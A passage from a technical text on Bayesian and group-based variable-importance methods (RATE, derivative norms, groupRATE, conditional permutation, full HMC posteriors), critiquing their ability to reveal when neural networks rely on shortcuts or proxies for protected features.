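Ish-Horowicz and colleagues also applied RATE to real data, using two tasks from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and a collection of film reviews. Gradients did best on one of the MNIST tasks, telling zeros from ones, so using a posterior does not guarantee a better ranking even on simple images.

RATE gives each input one score for the whole dataset. The score makes sense only if the input means the same thing in every case, because the projection compares the values in one column across cases. The digits in MNIST are centred, so a pixel in the middle is often dark for a zero and bright for a one. In text, a column that records whether a review contains "wonderful" also meets this condition, but a column that holds the fifth word of each review does not.

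A hospital tag that always appears in the same corner of an X-ray meets this condition. Suppose that half the images have a tag, that it covers a single pixel, and that the network outputs 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise. The covariance between that pixel and the output is 0.25. If the tag is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, each of those pixels shows it in only 0.5 per cent of the images, and the covariance falls to 0.0025, although the network relies on the tag just as much. In real X-rays, the same pixel would also show bone in one image and background in another, which could easily hide so small a covariance.

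A gradient map doesn't have this difficulty, since it describes one image at a time and can highlight the tag wherever it is. To use RATE, an auditor would have to add up or relabel the pixels so that one column records whether a tag appears anywhere in the image. The auditor can do this only for a shortcut they already suspect.

Size is also an obstacle. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues say their implementation can handle roughly 10,000 inputs and 100,000 cases, which rules out even a 224 by 224 image, with its 50,176 pixels.

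## Credible intervals and inclusion probabilities for a network's inputs

RATE ranks a network's inputs, but an auditor cannot determine from its threshold of 1/p how often the method would flag a shortcut that has no effect. A credible interval seems to provide such an error rate. The analyst selects an input if the 95 per cent interval for its importance excludes zero, and expects few false alarms. In *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, Liu (2019) developed this rule for Bayesian neural networks and proved theorems to support it.

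### The derivative norm

Liu scores input p by its *derivative norm*, the average squared partial derivative of the output over the n cases in the data:

ψₚ(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ) / ∂xₚ)²

Squaring the slopes prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. For the network f = a·s + b·c, the shortcut s scores a² and the legitimate input c scores b², regardless of the correlation between them. The score therefore measures reliance directly for any one network, whereas RATE's covariances assigned importance to s because it was correlated with c.

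The analyst draws many networks from the posterior and computes the score of each, which gives a posterior for the score. The middle 95 per cent of these values form the credible interval. When there are many inputs, Liu uses simultaneous intervals, which should all contain their true values at once in 95 per cent of datasets. Without them, 100 independent decisions, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, would include at least one error with probability 0.994.

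### Why the score needs a correction

The raw score can never be negative, so its interval practically always excludes zero. In the earlier regression with 100 cases and a correlation of 0.99, the interval for the shortcut's weight a includes zero, but the interval for a² runs from 0.0003 to 1.55. An analyst who applied Liu's rule to the raw score would select s and every other input.

Noise also pushes the score upwards. Suppose the prior is so wide that it has no effect, and let v be the variance of the estimate of a. The estimate misses the true weight a₀ by an error with variance v, and the posterior then spreads around the estimate with variance v again. Averaged over datasets and posterior draws, a² is therefore

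a₀² + 2v

Liu subtracts a correction, ηₙ, that shrinks as the data grow:

ψₚᶜ(f) = ψₚ(f) − ηₙ

The corrected score can be negative, so its interval can include zero.

### Two theorems and their conditions

Write f₀ for the function that generated the labels before noise, and Ψₚ(f₀) for its average squared derivative over the population. Liu's first theorem concerns accuracy. If the posterior for the network's predictions closes in on f₀ at some rate εₙ, the posterior for every importance score closes in on its true value at least as fast. In symbols, for any sequence Mₙ that grows without limit,

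E₀ Π( maxₚ |ψₚ(f) − Ψₚ(f₀)| > Mₙεₙ | data ) → 0

Here Π is posterior probability and E₀ is the average over datasets. Liu also proves that εₙ can be about n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, when f₀ is a network of the assumed kind. For a general function with two derivatives and 25 inputs, the usual rate is about n^(−4/29), so halving the error would take about 150 times as many cases, compared with four times as many at the n^(−1/2) rate.

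The second theorem concerns uncertainty. Let Dₚ be the operation that turns a function into its partial derivative with respect to input p, and let Hₚ = DₚᵀDₚ. In large samples the posterior of the corrected score becomes normal:

√n · (ψₚᶜ(f) − ψ̂ₚᶜ) → N(0, 4‖Hₚf₀‖²)

The centre, ψ̂ₚᶜ, is an unbiased estimate of the true importance, and its sampling error has the same spread as the posterior. A 95 per cent credible interval therefore contains the true importance in 95 per cent of datasets. This result is a Bernstein–von Mises theorem. A third theorem extends it to all the inputs jointly, which justifies the simultaneous intervals.

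These results depend on several conditions:

- The network can represent f₀.
- The noise is normal and its variance is known.
- The number of inputs stays fixed as the data grow.
- The network's width grows more slowly than √n.
- The posterior for the predictions concentrates on f₀, and the analyst computes it accurately.

Liu notes that successful image classifiers had about 1,000 units in their output layer and 14 million training images, which makes √n about 3,700. An audit would more often fail the first and last conditions. Nobody knows whether a given network can represent the process behind a set of X-rays, and Liu acknowledges that exact intervals require sampling methods that can be infeasible for large datasets.

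### Accurate predictions and correlated inputs

The first theorem may seem to contradict the earlier finding that networks with a + b = 1 can make nearly the same predictions while relying on different inputs. The two are compatible because the theorem describes what happens as the data grow, and correlation determines how much data that takes. If s and c have variance 1 and correlation ρ, an error in the weights that changes the predictions by a mean square of δ can change a by as much as

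√(δ / (1 − ρ²))

When s and c have a correlation of 0.99, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the network that uses only s and the one that uses only c is just 0.02, but their scores for s are 1 and 0, respectively.

Liu later co-wrote an extension, *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (Deng, Coker and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022), which states the necessary condition explicitly. There must be a constant C such that the mean squared derivative of any function in the model is at most C times the function's mean square. For s and c, the smallest such C is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 50 at a correlation of 0.99. If the inputs are identical, no such constant exists, because s − c is zero on every case but has a slope of 1 in s. Deng and colleagues argue that limiting how steep the model can be is enough to guarantee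 the condition, but s − c is a counterexample because it is not steep.

Their supplement also wrongly bounds the difference between two squared norms by the squared norm of their difference. If the true weight is 1 and the network's is 1.1, the scores, which are the squared weights, differ by 0.21, but the squared difference between the weights is only 0.01. The scores still converge to the truth without this step, but the proof does not establish the claimed speed of convergence for inputs that matter. The step is valid for an unused input because its true score is zero.

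Correlation also widens the intervals in the second theorem. In the linear example with noise variance 1, the limiting variance for s is 4a²/(1 − ρ²). If the true weight is 1, then under the normal approximation it takes about 15 cases for an interval to exclude zero when the inputs are uncorrelated, and about 770 when their correlation is 0.99.

### No error rate for an unused input

The limiting variance is zero when the labels do not depend on input p, because then Dₚf₀ = 0 and so Hₚf₀ = 0. In the linear case, a small error in a changes a² by about 2a times that error, which is zero when a = 0. When the limiting variance is zero, the theorem establishes only that √n times the corrected score shrinks to zero. It does not give the shape of the posterior at the smaller scale on which the score varies, so it does not determine how often an interval for an unused input will wrongly exclude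 zero.

That error rate depends on the correction ηₙ, but the theorem does not specify the correction's exact size. In the linear example with a very wide prior, Liu's formula gives a correction of v, but removing the whole average bias would take 2v. Both shrink in proportion to 1/n, too fast to affect the theorem's limit. With no correction, the rule selects an unused shortcut in every dataset. Subtracting v reduces this to about 0.3 per cent of datasets, and subtracting 2v to about 0.07 per cent. None of these rates is the 5 per cent that the interval's name suggests. An ordinary interval for the weight a would have an error rate of exactly 5 per cent here, so the mismatch comes from squaring the weight.

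A low false-alarm rate makes real effects harder to find. Once v is subtracted, the estimate must be about 2.96 standard deviations from zero for the rule to select an input, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. In a nonlinear network, an auditor also has no simple formula for the error rate.

The 2022 extension does not solve this. Deng and colleagues drop the correction and state the limit as

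√n · (ψⱼ(f) − ψⱼ(f₀)) → N(0, 4σ²‖Hⱼf₀‖²)

where σ² is the noise variance. This is still zero for an unused input. In their experiments they rank inputs by the posterior mean of the score, which needs no interval. But the posterior mean adds the squared estimate to the posterior variance, so uncertainty alone can raise an input's rank. In the example with 100 cases, the shortcut's mean score is 0.31, and 0.25 of that is posterior variance.

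They also propose a more useful quantity for an audit, the posterior probability that the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose an auditor tolerates a weight on s between −0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to a score of at most 0.04. In the earlier regression at a correlation of 0.99, the probability that the score exceeds 0.04 is 0.72 with 100 cases, 0.36 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. An input exactly at the threshold also has a limiting variance above zero, so the theorem applies there. The auditor has to justify the threshold, but would have to decide how much reliance matters anyway.

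### How well the intervals found relevant inputs

Liu ran the experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive sampling method whose draws come close to the exact posterior. In the first set, the outcome depended on five of up to 200 inputs, and the datasets had 100 to 2,000 cases. The networks learned importance faster than they learned to predict. When the network could not represent the true function exactly, importance scores still improved with more data, but much more slowly. Liu also checked the second theorem by comparing the posterior's spread and shape with the normal limit, and both approached it as the data grew. Those checks do not measure how often credible intervals for unused inputs exclude zero.

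The second set tested input selection. A small network with five hidden units generated the outcomes from five inputs out of a total of 25, 75 or 200, and Liu fitted a Bayesian network with 50 hidden units. The comparison methods included random forests and the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. Some of the methods used *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the inputs. The copies have no effect on the outcome, and these methods select an input only if it scores clearly higher than its copy. Two other methods were neural networks that select inputs through their first-layer weights.

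The table gives F1 scores averaged over 20 repeats. F1 combines the share of selected inputs that are relevant with the share of relevant inputs that the method selects, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | 25 inputs, 250 cases | 25 inputs, 500 cases | 75 inputs, 250 cases | 75 inputs, 500 cases | 200 inputs, 250 cases | 200 inputs, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible intervals | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
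| Lasso with knockoffs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Random forest with a permutation test | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Random forest with knockoffs | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Network with penalised input weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Network with inclusion probabilities on input weights | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

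The intervals were most useful with 200 inputs, where they had the highest F1 score at four of the six sample sizes. But F1 combines false inclusions and missed inputs, which an auditor would want to measure separately. With five relevant inputs, a score of 0.92 could mean that the method found all five and added about one irrelevant input, or that it added none but often missed one of the five.

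Liu does not describe how the inputs were drawn or whether they were correlated, so we cannot tell from these results how the rule performs when a shortcut closely tracks a legitimate input. Deng and colleagues did use correlated inputs, taken from real data on census records, heart patients and patients with heart attacks, and simulated outcomes that depended on five of those inputs. For comparison, they also used synthetic data with independent inputs. The next table gives the AUC for ranking relevant inputs above irrelevant ones, with 1,000 cases, 100 inputs and one of their four kinds of outcome function.

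| Method | Independent inputs | Census inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative norm on a random forest | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Derivative norm on a neural network | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Inclusion proportions in Bayesian trees | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Random forest with knockoffs | 0.97 | 0.57 |

On the census data, performance declined less for the derivative norm than for the alternatives. Correlation may not be the only reason for the declines, because the census data also contain many categorical inputs. The test is also easier than it looks, because only 13 of the 100 inputs were real census variables and Deng and colleagues filled the other 87 columns with independent random numbers. Of the 95 irrelevant inputs, 87 were therefore uncorrelated with the relevant ones.

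### The wrong target, and the jump again

Both papers estimate variable importance for f₀, the function that generated the labels, rather than for a particular trained network. If the labels come from c alone, the true score of s is zero and the posterior should eventually concentrate there. But in a deployed network with a = 0.9, the score of s is 0.81. An auditor who looked only at the posterior could therefore wrongly clear the network, and more data would make that conclusion look more certain. With access to the network, the auditor could compute the score without a posterior.

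Liu's score can also miss a network's reliance on a yes/no input, because it is based on the gradient. In the earlier loan model, the protected feature a determines the decision, but the norm of the derivative with respect to a is less than one millionth.

Deng and colleagues fix this by replacing the derivative of a yes/no input with a difference:

ψⱼ(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xⱼ = 1, other inputs of case i) − f(xⱼ = 0, other inputs of case i))²

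The loan model then scores almost 1. This version also gives correct scores for the two approval rules on which the covariance score was misleading. The score for a is 0 under Rule 1 (approve if b = 1) and 1 under Rule 2 (approve if b = a), because squaring stops the opposite effects of a under Rule 2 from cancelling.

The difference still depends on the network's outputs for combinations of inputs that may be rare. If a protected feature and a permitted proxy agree in 99 per cent of records, changing only the protected feature nearly always produces a record in which the two disagree, as they do in only 1 per cent of the data. The posterior for the difference will be wide unless the data contain enough such records or the model assumes that the pattern in the other records also holds for them.

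### Inclusion probabilities for weights

The network with inclusion probabilities did poorly in Liu's comparison, and Liu blames measuring importance by first-layer weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. A hidden ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weight out of it changes neither the network's function nor the derivative norm, even though the first-layer weights have doubled.

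In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) trace whole routes through the network instead of relying on the size of first-layer weights. They give each weight an inclusion indicator, as Bayesian variable selection does for each input. Every input also connects directly to every later layer, so a simple relationship can bypass the hidden units.

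Training fits an approximate posterior that gives each weight a mean, a standard deviation and an inclusion probability. One version of this posterior treats all the weights as independent, and another allows some dependence within a layer. Høyheim and colleagues keep the weights with an inclusion probability above 0.5 and look for *active paths*, which are chains of kept weights from an input to the output. An input without an active path cannot affect the reduced network's output. If an organisation deploys the reduced network, an auditor gets an exact answer about that network, which a posterior over possible networks cannot give.

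However, the inclusion probabilities are for weights, not inputs. Suppose ten weights lead from the shortcut to hidden units that affect the output, each included independently with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one is in the network is 0.97, but the rule drops all ten. Duplicate columns caused the same problem in regression, but in a network it can arise for a single column because many weights connect that column to the output.

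For individual predictions, Høyheim and colleagues use ReLU units, which make the network exactly linear in a small region around almost any case. The contribution of each input is its slope in that region:

β = ∇f(xᵢ)

Repeated draws of the kept weights give a credible interval for each slope. In a network that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, the slope for meat weight differed among three animals. These explanations describe the local slope exactly, but as gradients they can miss a yes/no feature.

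### A redundant input in every run

Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a case much like s and c. They generated 64,000 training cases with four inputs, and the label depended on whether x₁ + x₂ was above its median. The input x₃ was redundant, but they correlated it with x₁ by mixing the two in different proportions. A second problem added squares and a product of x₁ and x₂. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the network included x₃.

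| Correlation of x₃ with x₁ | Simple problem, independent weights | Simple problem, dependent weights | Problem with squares, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.71 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Høyheim and colleagues write that their method selects the right inputs in the second problem, and that a non-Bayesian network with penalised weights struggles at high correlations. But at a correlation of 0.99, both methods included x₃ in every run.

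Including x₃ is a mistake as a description of the labels, but it may be correct as a description of the trained network, because x₃ has an active path. The accuracy of the simple model suggests that this path has a small weight. If x₃ almost entirely replaced x₁, about 2.5 per cent of cases would be misclassified. The networks were right about 99.9 per cent of the time, so the weight on x₃ can have been at most about 0.06, relative to a weight of 1 on x₂. A high inclusion probability is evidence that a weight is not zero, but an auditor also needs to know how large the weight is.

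A linear Bayesian model in the same experiments failed in a different way. It could not fit the problem with squares and was right only about 56 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.99, the version with independent weights kept x₂ and x₁ in five runs, and x₂ and x₃ in the other five. An auditor who ran it once would have seen a clear choice between x₁ and x₃, with no sign that the other could have replaced it. Høyheim and colleagues also report that the starting values of the inclusion probabilities influence which structure their networks end up with, so an audit should repeat the fit from several starting points.

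The method can produce very small networks. On the MNIST digits, the version with dependent weights classified about 97 per cent of images correctly with around 900 of its 1.3 million weights. The method was less accurate on photographs of faces with three expressions, where the version with independent weights used a median of 24 weights and was right 59.6 per cent of the time. A version with convolutional layers, which detect local patterns anywhere in an image, reached 76.8 per cent. However, active paths are not defined for convolutional or transformer layers, so they cannot be used to explain the more accurate network. An auditor looking for a hospital's tag in X-rays would face the same trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

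## Scoring correlated inputs as a group

When two inputs nearly always agree, estimating their combined effect can take far less data than estimating their separate effects. In the regression with 100 cases, the posterior for the sum of the weights on the shortcut s and the legitimate input c was narrow, although either weight alone could have been zero. An analyst can therefore score correlated inputs as a group, which can reveal a signal that would be too small to notice when divided among single-input scores. But the finding then applies to the whole group, so an auditor's conclusion depends partly on the choice of groups.

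### The groupRATE formula

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* extends RATE to groups under the name *groupRATE*. The analyst sets all the effects in a group to zero at once and measures how far the posterior for the remaining effects moves. With a normal posterior, the divergence for group g is

KLD_g = ½[tr(Ω_out Λ_out) − log|Ω_out Λ_out| − (p − k) + μ_gᵀ Δ_g μ_g]

Δ_g = Λ_linkᵀ Λ_out⁻¹ Λ_link

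Here p is the number of inputs, k is the number in the group, and μ_g is the vector of posterior means of the group's effects. Ω_out is the covariance matrix of the effects outside the group. In the precision matrix for all the effects, Λ_out is the block for the effects outside the group, and Λ_link is the block that connects them to the effects inside it. tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and vertical bars denote a determinant.

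The first three terms measure how much fixing the group's effects narrows the posterior for the other effects, and the last term measures how far it shifts their means. As with single inputs, each group's score is its divergence divided by the total over all groups.

### Genes in mice

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues tested groupRATE on about 2,000 mice with roughly 10,000 genetic markers. They grouped the markers by gene into 3,749 groups and trained networks to predict two traits, body mass index and HDL cholesterol. They called a gene significant if it scored more than 1/3,749, the average score. For comparison, they fitted a random forest and a group lasso to the network as mimic models. A group lasso is a linear regression whose penalty drops whole groups of inputs.

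| Method | Significant genes, body mass index | Significant genes, HDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| groupRATE | 49 | 44 |
| Group lasso | 11 | 5 |
| Random forest | 33 | 24 |

The researchers then checked these genes against a public database of links between genes and traits. Genes annotated for body mass index were over-represented among the 49, and genes annotated for HDL cholesterol among the 44, both at a false discovery rate below 5 per cent. The highest-scoring gene for body mass index was Sgcz, whose human counterpart may also influence body mass. No relevant annotations were over-represented in the group lasso's lists.

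The agreement with annotated genes is only supporting evidence, because nobody has a complete list of the genes that affect these traits. The extra genes that groupRATE found could be real effects or false positives. Over-representation is also a property of the whole list, so it doesn't confirm any single gene on it. Neighbouring genes often have correlated markers, so a gene with no effect can score highly because of the gene next to it.

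Computing the effects as covariances between each marker and the network's output adds to this last problem. The paper's supplement relates these covariances to the t-tests that geneticists run on one marker at a time, and for standardised inputs both rank the markers in the same order. groupRATE therefore starts from marginal associations, which can come entirely from a marker's correlation with its neighbours.

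### A complete group can score zero

Like RATE for single inputs, groupRATE measures how closely a group's effects are tied to the effects outside it. A group can therefore score zero however large its effects are. Suppose a group contains all the inputs that are correlated with one another, and the posterior for its effects is independent of the rest. Then Λ_link is zero, so Δ_g is zero and the last term of the formula disappears. Λ_out is the inverse of Ω_out, so their product is the identity matrix, which has trace p − k and log determinant zero. The first three terms therefore cancel as well.

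We can see how this affects a ranking by adding two useless inputs, u and v, to the regression with 100 cases and a correlation of 0.99 between s and c. u and v have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with s, c or the labels. If we use the coefficients as effects and score each input separately, s and c together receive 0.999 of the total. If we instead group s and c but keep u and v separate, the scores are as follows.

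| Group | Divergence | groupRATE |
|---|---|---|
| s and c | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| v | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The threshold is 1/3, so the rule selects the two useless inputs and misses the only pair that matters. Using covariances as effects gives the same scores. Clustering inputs by correlation is a common remedy for collinearity, but the resulting groups are nearly independent of each other, and the score performs worst on such groups.

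Effects in a neural network are unlikely to be exactly independent, because they all depend on the same output weights. The mouse study had the opposite problem of too much dependence, as did the single-input simulations. Its roughly 10,000 effects all depended on 512 uncertain output weights, so their covariance matrix has no inverse.

A posterior can still support a group score if the analyst measures the group's own contribution. The analyst could draw many pairs of weights (a, b) for s and c from the posterior and calculate the standard deviation of a·s + b·c for each pair. This standard deviation is close to a + b, whose credible interval was well above zero, and it doesn't depend on how s and c are related to u and v.

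### Conditional permutation importance

Other group measures need no posterior. The simplest shuffles the group's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error rises. But shuffling breaks the group's link to the other inputs, so the model has to make predictions for combinations that were rare or absent in training. *Conditional permutation importance* instead shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict.

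Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, extended this method to groups, or "blocks". The block version works as follows:

1. Train the prediction model, and train a random forest to predict the group's inputs from all the others.
2. On test cases, subtract the forest's predictions from the group's actual values to get residuals.
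3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases, keeping each case's residuals for the group together.
4. Add the shuffled residuals to the forest's predictions. This gives new values for the group that still fit the other inputs.
5. Run the model on the new values and record the increase in loss. Repeat the shuffling and average the results.
6. Divide the average increase by its standard error, and convert the result to a p-value.

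For a numerical outcome, the score is

m = average of [(y − f(x̃))² − (y − f(x))²]

where x is the original case and x̃ is the same case with new values for the group.

Chamma and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 50 inputs in ten groups of five. Inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between groups ranged from 0 to 0.8. One input from each of the first five groups affected the outcome. Over 100 runs, the block version with a neural network kept the false-positive rate at its 5 per cent target at every correlation. Ordinary shuffling with the same kind of network exceeded the target when the correlation between groups was high. The same researchers had found this contrast for single inputs in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023).

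Conditional permutation did not fully reach the 5 per cent target at high correlations when a random forest replaced the network. The forest explained about 80 per cent of the variance in the outcome, compared with about 95 per cent for the network. Chamma and colleagues also measured power, the share of the informative groups that each method detected, and report that the conditional and ordinary versions both did well. Conditional permutation's lower error rate therefore did not come from missing real effects.

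They then applied the method to 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using 16 predefined groups of inputs to predict age. Lifestyle and education were among the most important groups, even after accounting for the brain-imaging groups. Removing the groups that were not significant had no visible effect on the average error, which was about 2.9 years.

### A false positive that is true of the network

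In these error rates, a detection counts as false if the input adds nothing to the prediction of the labels. An auditor wants to know whether the network relies on the input, so the two standards can conflict.

Suppose again that the labels come from c alone, so that s adds nothing once c is known. If the analyst replaces s with a new value drawn from its distribution given c, the new cases have the same distribution as the old ones. No model's expected loss changes, even if the model uses only s. Chamma and colleagues use this fact to prove that their test has the right error rate, but it also means that the test cannot detect reliance on a redundant shortcut.

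The table gives the expected increase in squared error for three networks of the form f = a·s + b·c. The correlation is 0.99, and s, c and the noise each have variance 1.

| Network | Shuffle s | Conditionally permute s | Conditionally permute c | Shuffle s and c together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only c | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Uses both equally | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Uses only s | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |

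Ordinary shuffling clearly separates the three networks. The 1.98 for s is a correct finding about the network, although it would count as a false positive in a simulation where methods are scored against what generated the labels. Conditional permutation gives s a score of zero for all three networks.

Scoring s and c together gives almost the same result for every network. The group score can show that a network uses the pair, but not that it relies on s specifically.

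The scores for c do fall as the network moves its weight to s. If the pair scores highly and c alone scores zero, the network must be using s, provided the auditor knows that c would improve predictions when s is available. The difference to detect is small. For the network that uses only c, the score of 0.04 reaches two standard errors with about 200 test cases.

Comparing outputs instead of losses is more direct. After conditional permutation of s, the network's output changes by a mean square of

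2a²(1 − ρ²)

which is 0.04 if the network uses only s and exactly zero if it ignores s. This calculation does not involve the labels, so noise in them cannot hide the change.

### Measures that share, split or leave out

Three more recent group measures treat shared information differently. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, work with models that add up a separate curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. They define a group's importance as the average size of its members' combined contribution:

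I_G = average of |f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k)|

The calculation needs no retraining and describes the fitted model itself. When Bosschieter and colleagues duplicated an input, training split the signal evenly between the copies. The pair scored twice as much as either copy, so the group score recovered the importance missing from each copy's individual score.

Contributions can also cancel. In another of their simulations, two highly correlated inputs pushed the prediction in opposite directions, and the pair scored less than either input alone. A low group score therefore doesn't rule out that the network relies on an input in the group. For example, a network might compute 2s − 2c, where s and c have a correlation of 0.999. If both inputs are normally distributed, each has an importance of about 1.60, but the pair has an importance of only 0.07. At a hospital where s is one unit higher for the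 same c, the network's output would be 2 higher.

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues simulated labels from this same formula, 2x₁ − 2x₂ plus noise, to compare their covariances with regression coefficients. They considered covariances near zero correct because the two effects nearly cancel, but this is reasonable only while the inputs stay correlated.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, want correlated inputs to share credit for the signal they carry. Their method has three steps:

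1. Transform the inputs into new coordinates that are statistically independent.
2. Measure how much the best prediction varies with each coordinate when the others are fixed.
3. Pass this importance back to the original inputs, according to the square of how fast each input changes with each coordinate.

A group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Du and colleagues show that two identical inputs can both get a positive score, whereas leave-out methods and conditional permutation give both zero. For example, suppose s and c have a correlation of 0.99 and the labels are generated from c alone. Under the standard transformation for normally distributed inputs, s receives 49% of the explained variance and c receives 51%.

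Du and colleagues suggest that the measure could help with audits and with diagnosing proxy use, but warn that a high score does not make an input indispensable. The score describes the best possible predictor for the population, not a deployed network. In this example, it attributes almost half of a signal to s, even though the best predictor takes that signal entirely from c.

Zhao and Williamson extend a leave-out method based on *minipatches*, which are random subsets of the cases and of the groups. The analyst fits a small model to each minipatch. To predict a case, the method averages the predictions of the models that did not train on it. It then makes a second prediction using only the models that also did not train on any member of the target group. The group's importance is the difference in loss between the two predictions.

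They tested this on 500 simulated datasets, each with 2,000 cases and 800 inputs in 14 groups. Three overlapping groups contained all 120 predictive inputs, and their confidence intervals were above zero in every dataset. But all three had the same average score, 0.0801, and the method could not tell them apart. Each pair shared some inputs, so a model trained on one group also used inputs from the other two. The second prediction therefore used the same models whichever of the three was the target. An auditor would also be unable to tell apart groups that share a proxy.

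Both papers also analysed data on 611 HIV viruses, using 14 biological groups of features to predict resistance to an antibody. Du and colleagues ranked the antibody's binding site, sites that vary together with it, and sites where attached sugars affect the antibody as the top three groups. Zhao and Williamson ranked the binding site, the site where the virus attaches to human cells, and exposed surface sites among the highest. Only the binding site is on both lists. The two papers defined resistance slightly differently and used different prediction models, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

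### Choosing groups for an audit

The choice of groups matters most when a protected feature has proxies. Suppose a lender calculates a credit score from three standardised inputs:

f = 0.1a + 0.6b + 0.5d

The input a is sex, coded −1 or 1 with equal numbers of each, b is years of unbroken employment, and d is savings. In the lender's data, a and b have a correlation of 0.8, and d is unrelated to both. The variance of the output is 0.716. The next table gives the variance of each group's combined contribution as a percentage of the output variance.

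| Choice of groups | Group that contains sex | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sex; employment; savings | 1% | 50% and 35% |
| Sex; employment and savings | 1% | 85% |
| Sex and employment; savings | 65% | 35% |

(The percentages add up to 100 only in the last row, because the first two leave out the covariance between sex and employment.)

Different groupings can produce different but correct descriptions of the same model. The lender could choose the second grouping, call employment and savings "financial history", and report that sex accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in scores, while a critic could choose the third and report that sex and its proxy account for 65 per cent.

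Changing only an applicant's recorded sex changes the score by 0.2, which is the relevant figure for a rule against using sex directly. The average scores of men and women differ by 1.16 because their employment histories also differ, and this gap is relevant to a rule against practices that look neutral but disadvantage one sex. Even the group's 65 per cent does not measure this gap, since 28 per cent of the group's variance comes from differences in employment that are unrelated to sex.

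Bosschieter and colleagues predicted deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement among 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A group of community factors, such as local income, education and insurance coverage, had about eight times the importance of race. But community factors can be proxies for race, and the training procedure splits shared signal among correlated inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the model's prediction depends on race through those factors. An auditor would have to score race and its likely proxies as another group, then compare the model's average predictions by race.

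Analysts still have to decide which inputs belong together, even when they use an algorithm to form the groups. Clustering by correlation would put s and c in the same group, and a group score could not separate them. Chamma and colleagues warn that clusters may mix dissimilar inputs and be hard to interpret, and that predefined groups can lead to poor inferences if the important inputs are spread across all of them. With Bosschieter and colleagues' measure, analysts can define groups after training, so it is easy to try several. A company could also search for the grouping that makes its model appear least dependent on a protected feature. An auditor should therefore fix the groups before seeing any scores and report the protected feature both alone and with its proxies.

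## Full posterior sampling when inputs are linearly dependent

Most posteriors for neural networks are rough approximations, so an auditor might hope that a more accurate one would show whether networks rely on a shortcut. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to compute the posterior of a modern image classifier as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle, simulates the particle's motion across the surface of the log posterior and records its position at intervals. Each draw took about an hour on 512 specialised processors, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

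The average prediction over 720 draws beat an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks on new photographs from CIFAR-10. But it did worse than a single ordinary network when the researchers heavily corrupted the photographs.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) attributed this failure to linear dependence among the inputs. They compared the Bayesian average with the *MAP solution* (for "maximum a posteriori"), the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, which is close to what ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44 per cent of the time and the MAP solution 69 per cent. On ordinary test photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate by more than 5 percentage points.

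### Inputs that are always zero

In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Let w be the weight from one of these "dead" pixels to a hidden unit, and let V be all the network's other weights. If the prior treats w as independent of V, then

p(w, V | D) = p(w) · p(V | D)

In other words, the posterior for w is the same as its prior. The proof has two steps:

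1. In every training case w is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the outputs. The likelihood therefore depends only on V, and p(D | w, V) = p(D | V).
2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(D | V) · p(V) · p(w). The first two factors contain only V and the last contains only w, so the posterior splits into the two parts above.

The MAP solution sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a normal prior with mean zero. Each posterior draw instead has a random w.

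These random weights do no harm until the dead pixels change. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to 100 dead pixels whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Izmailov and colleagues used both standard deviations in their MNIST tests. Each hidden unit's total input then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 3 × 0.1 = 3. The MAP solution ignores this noise.

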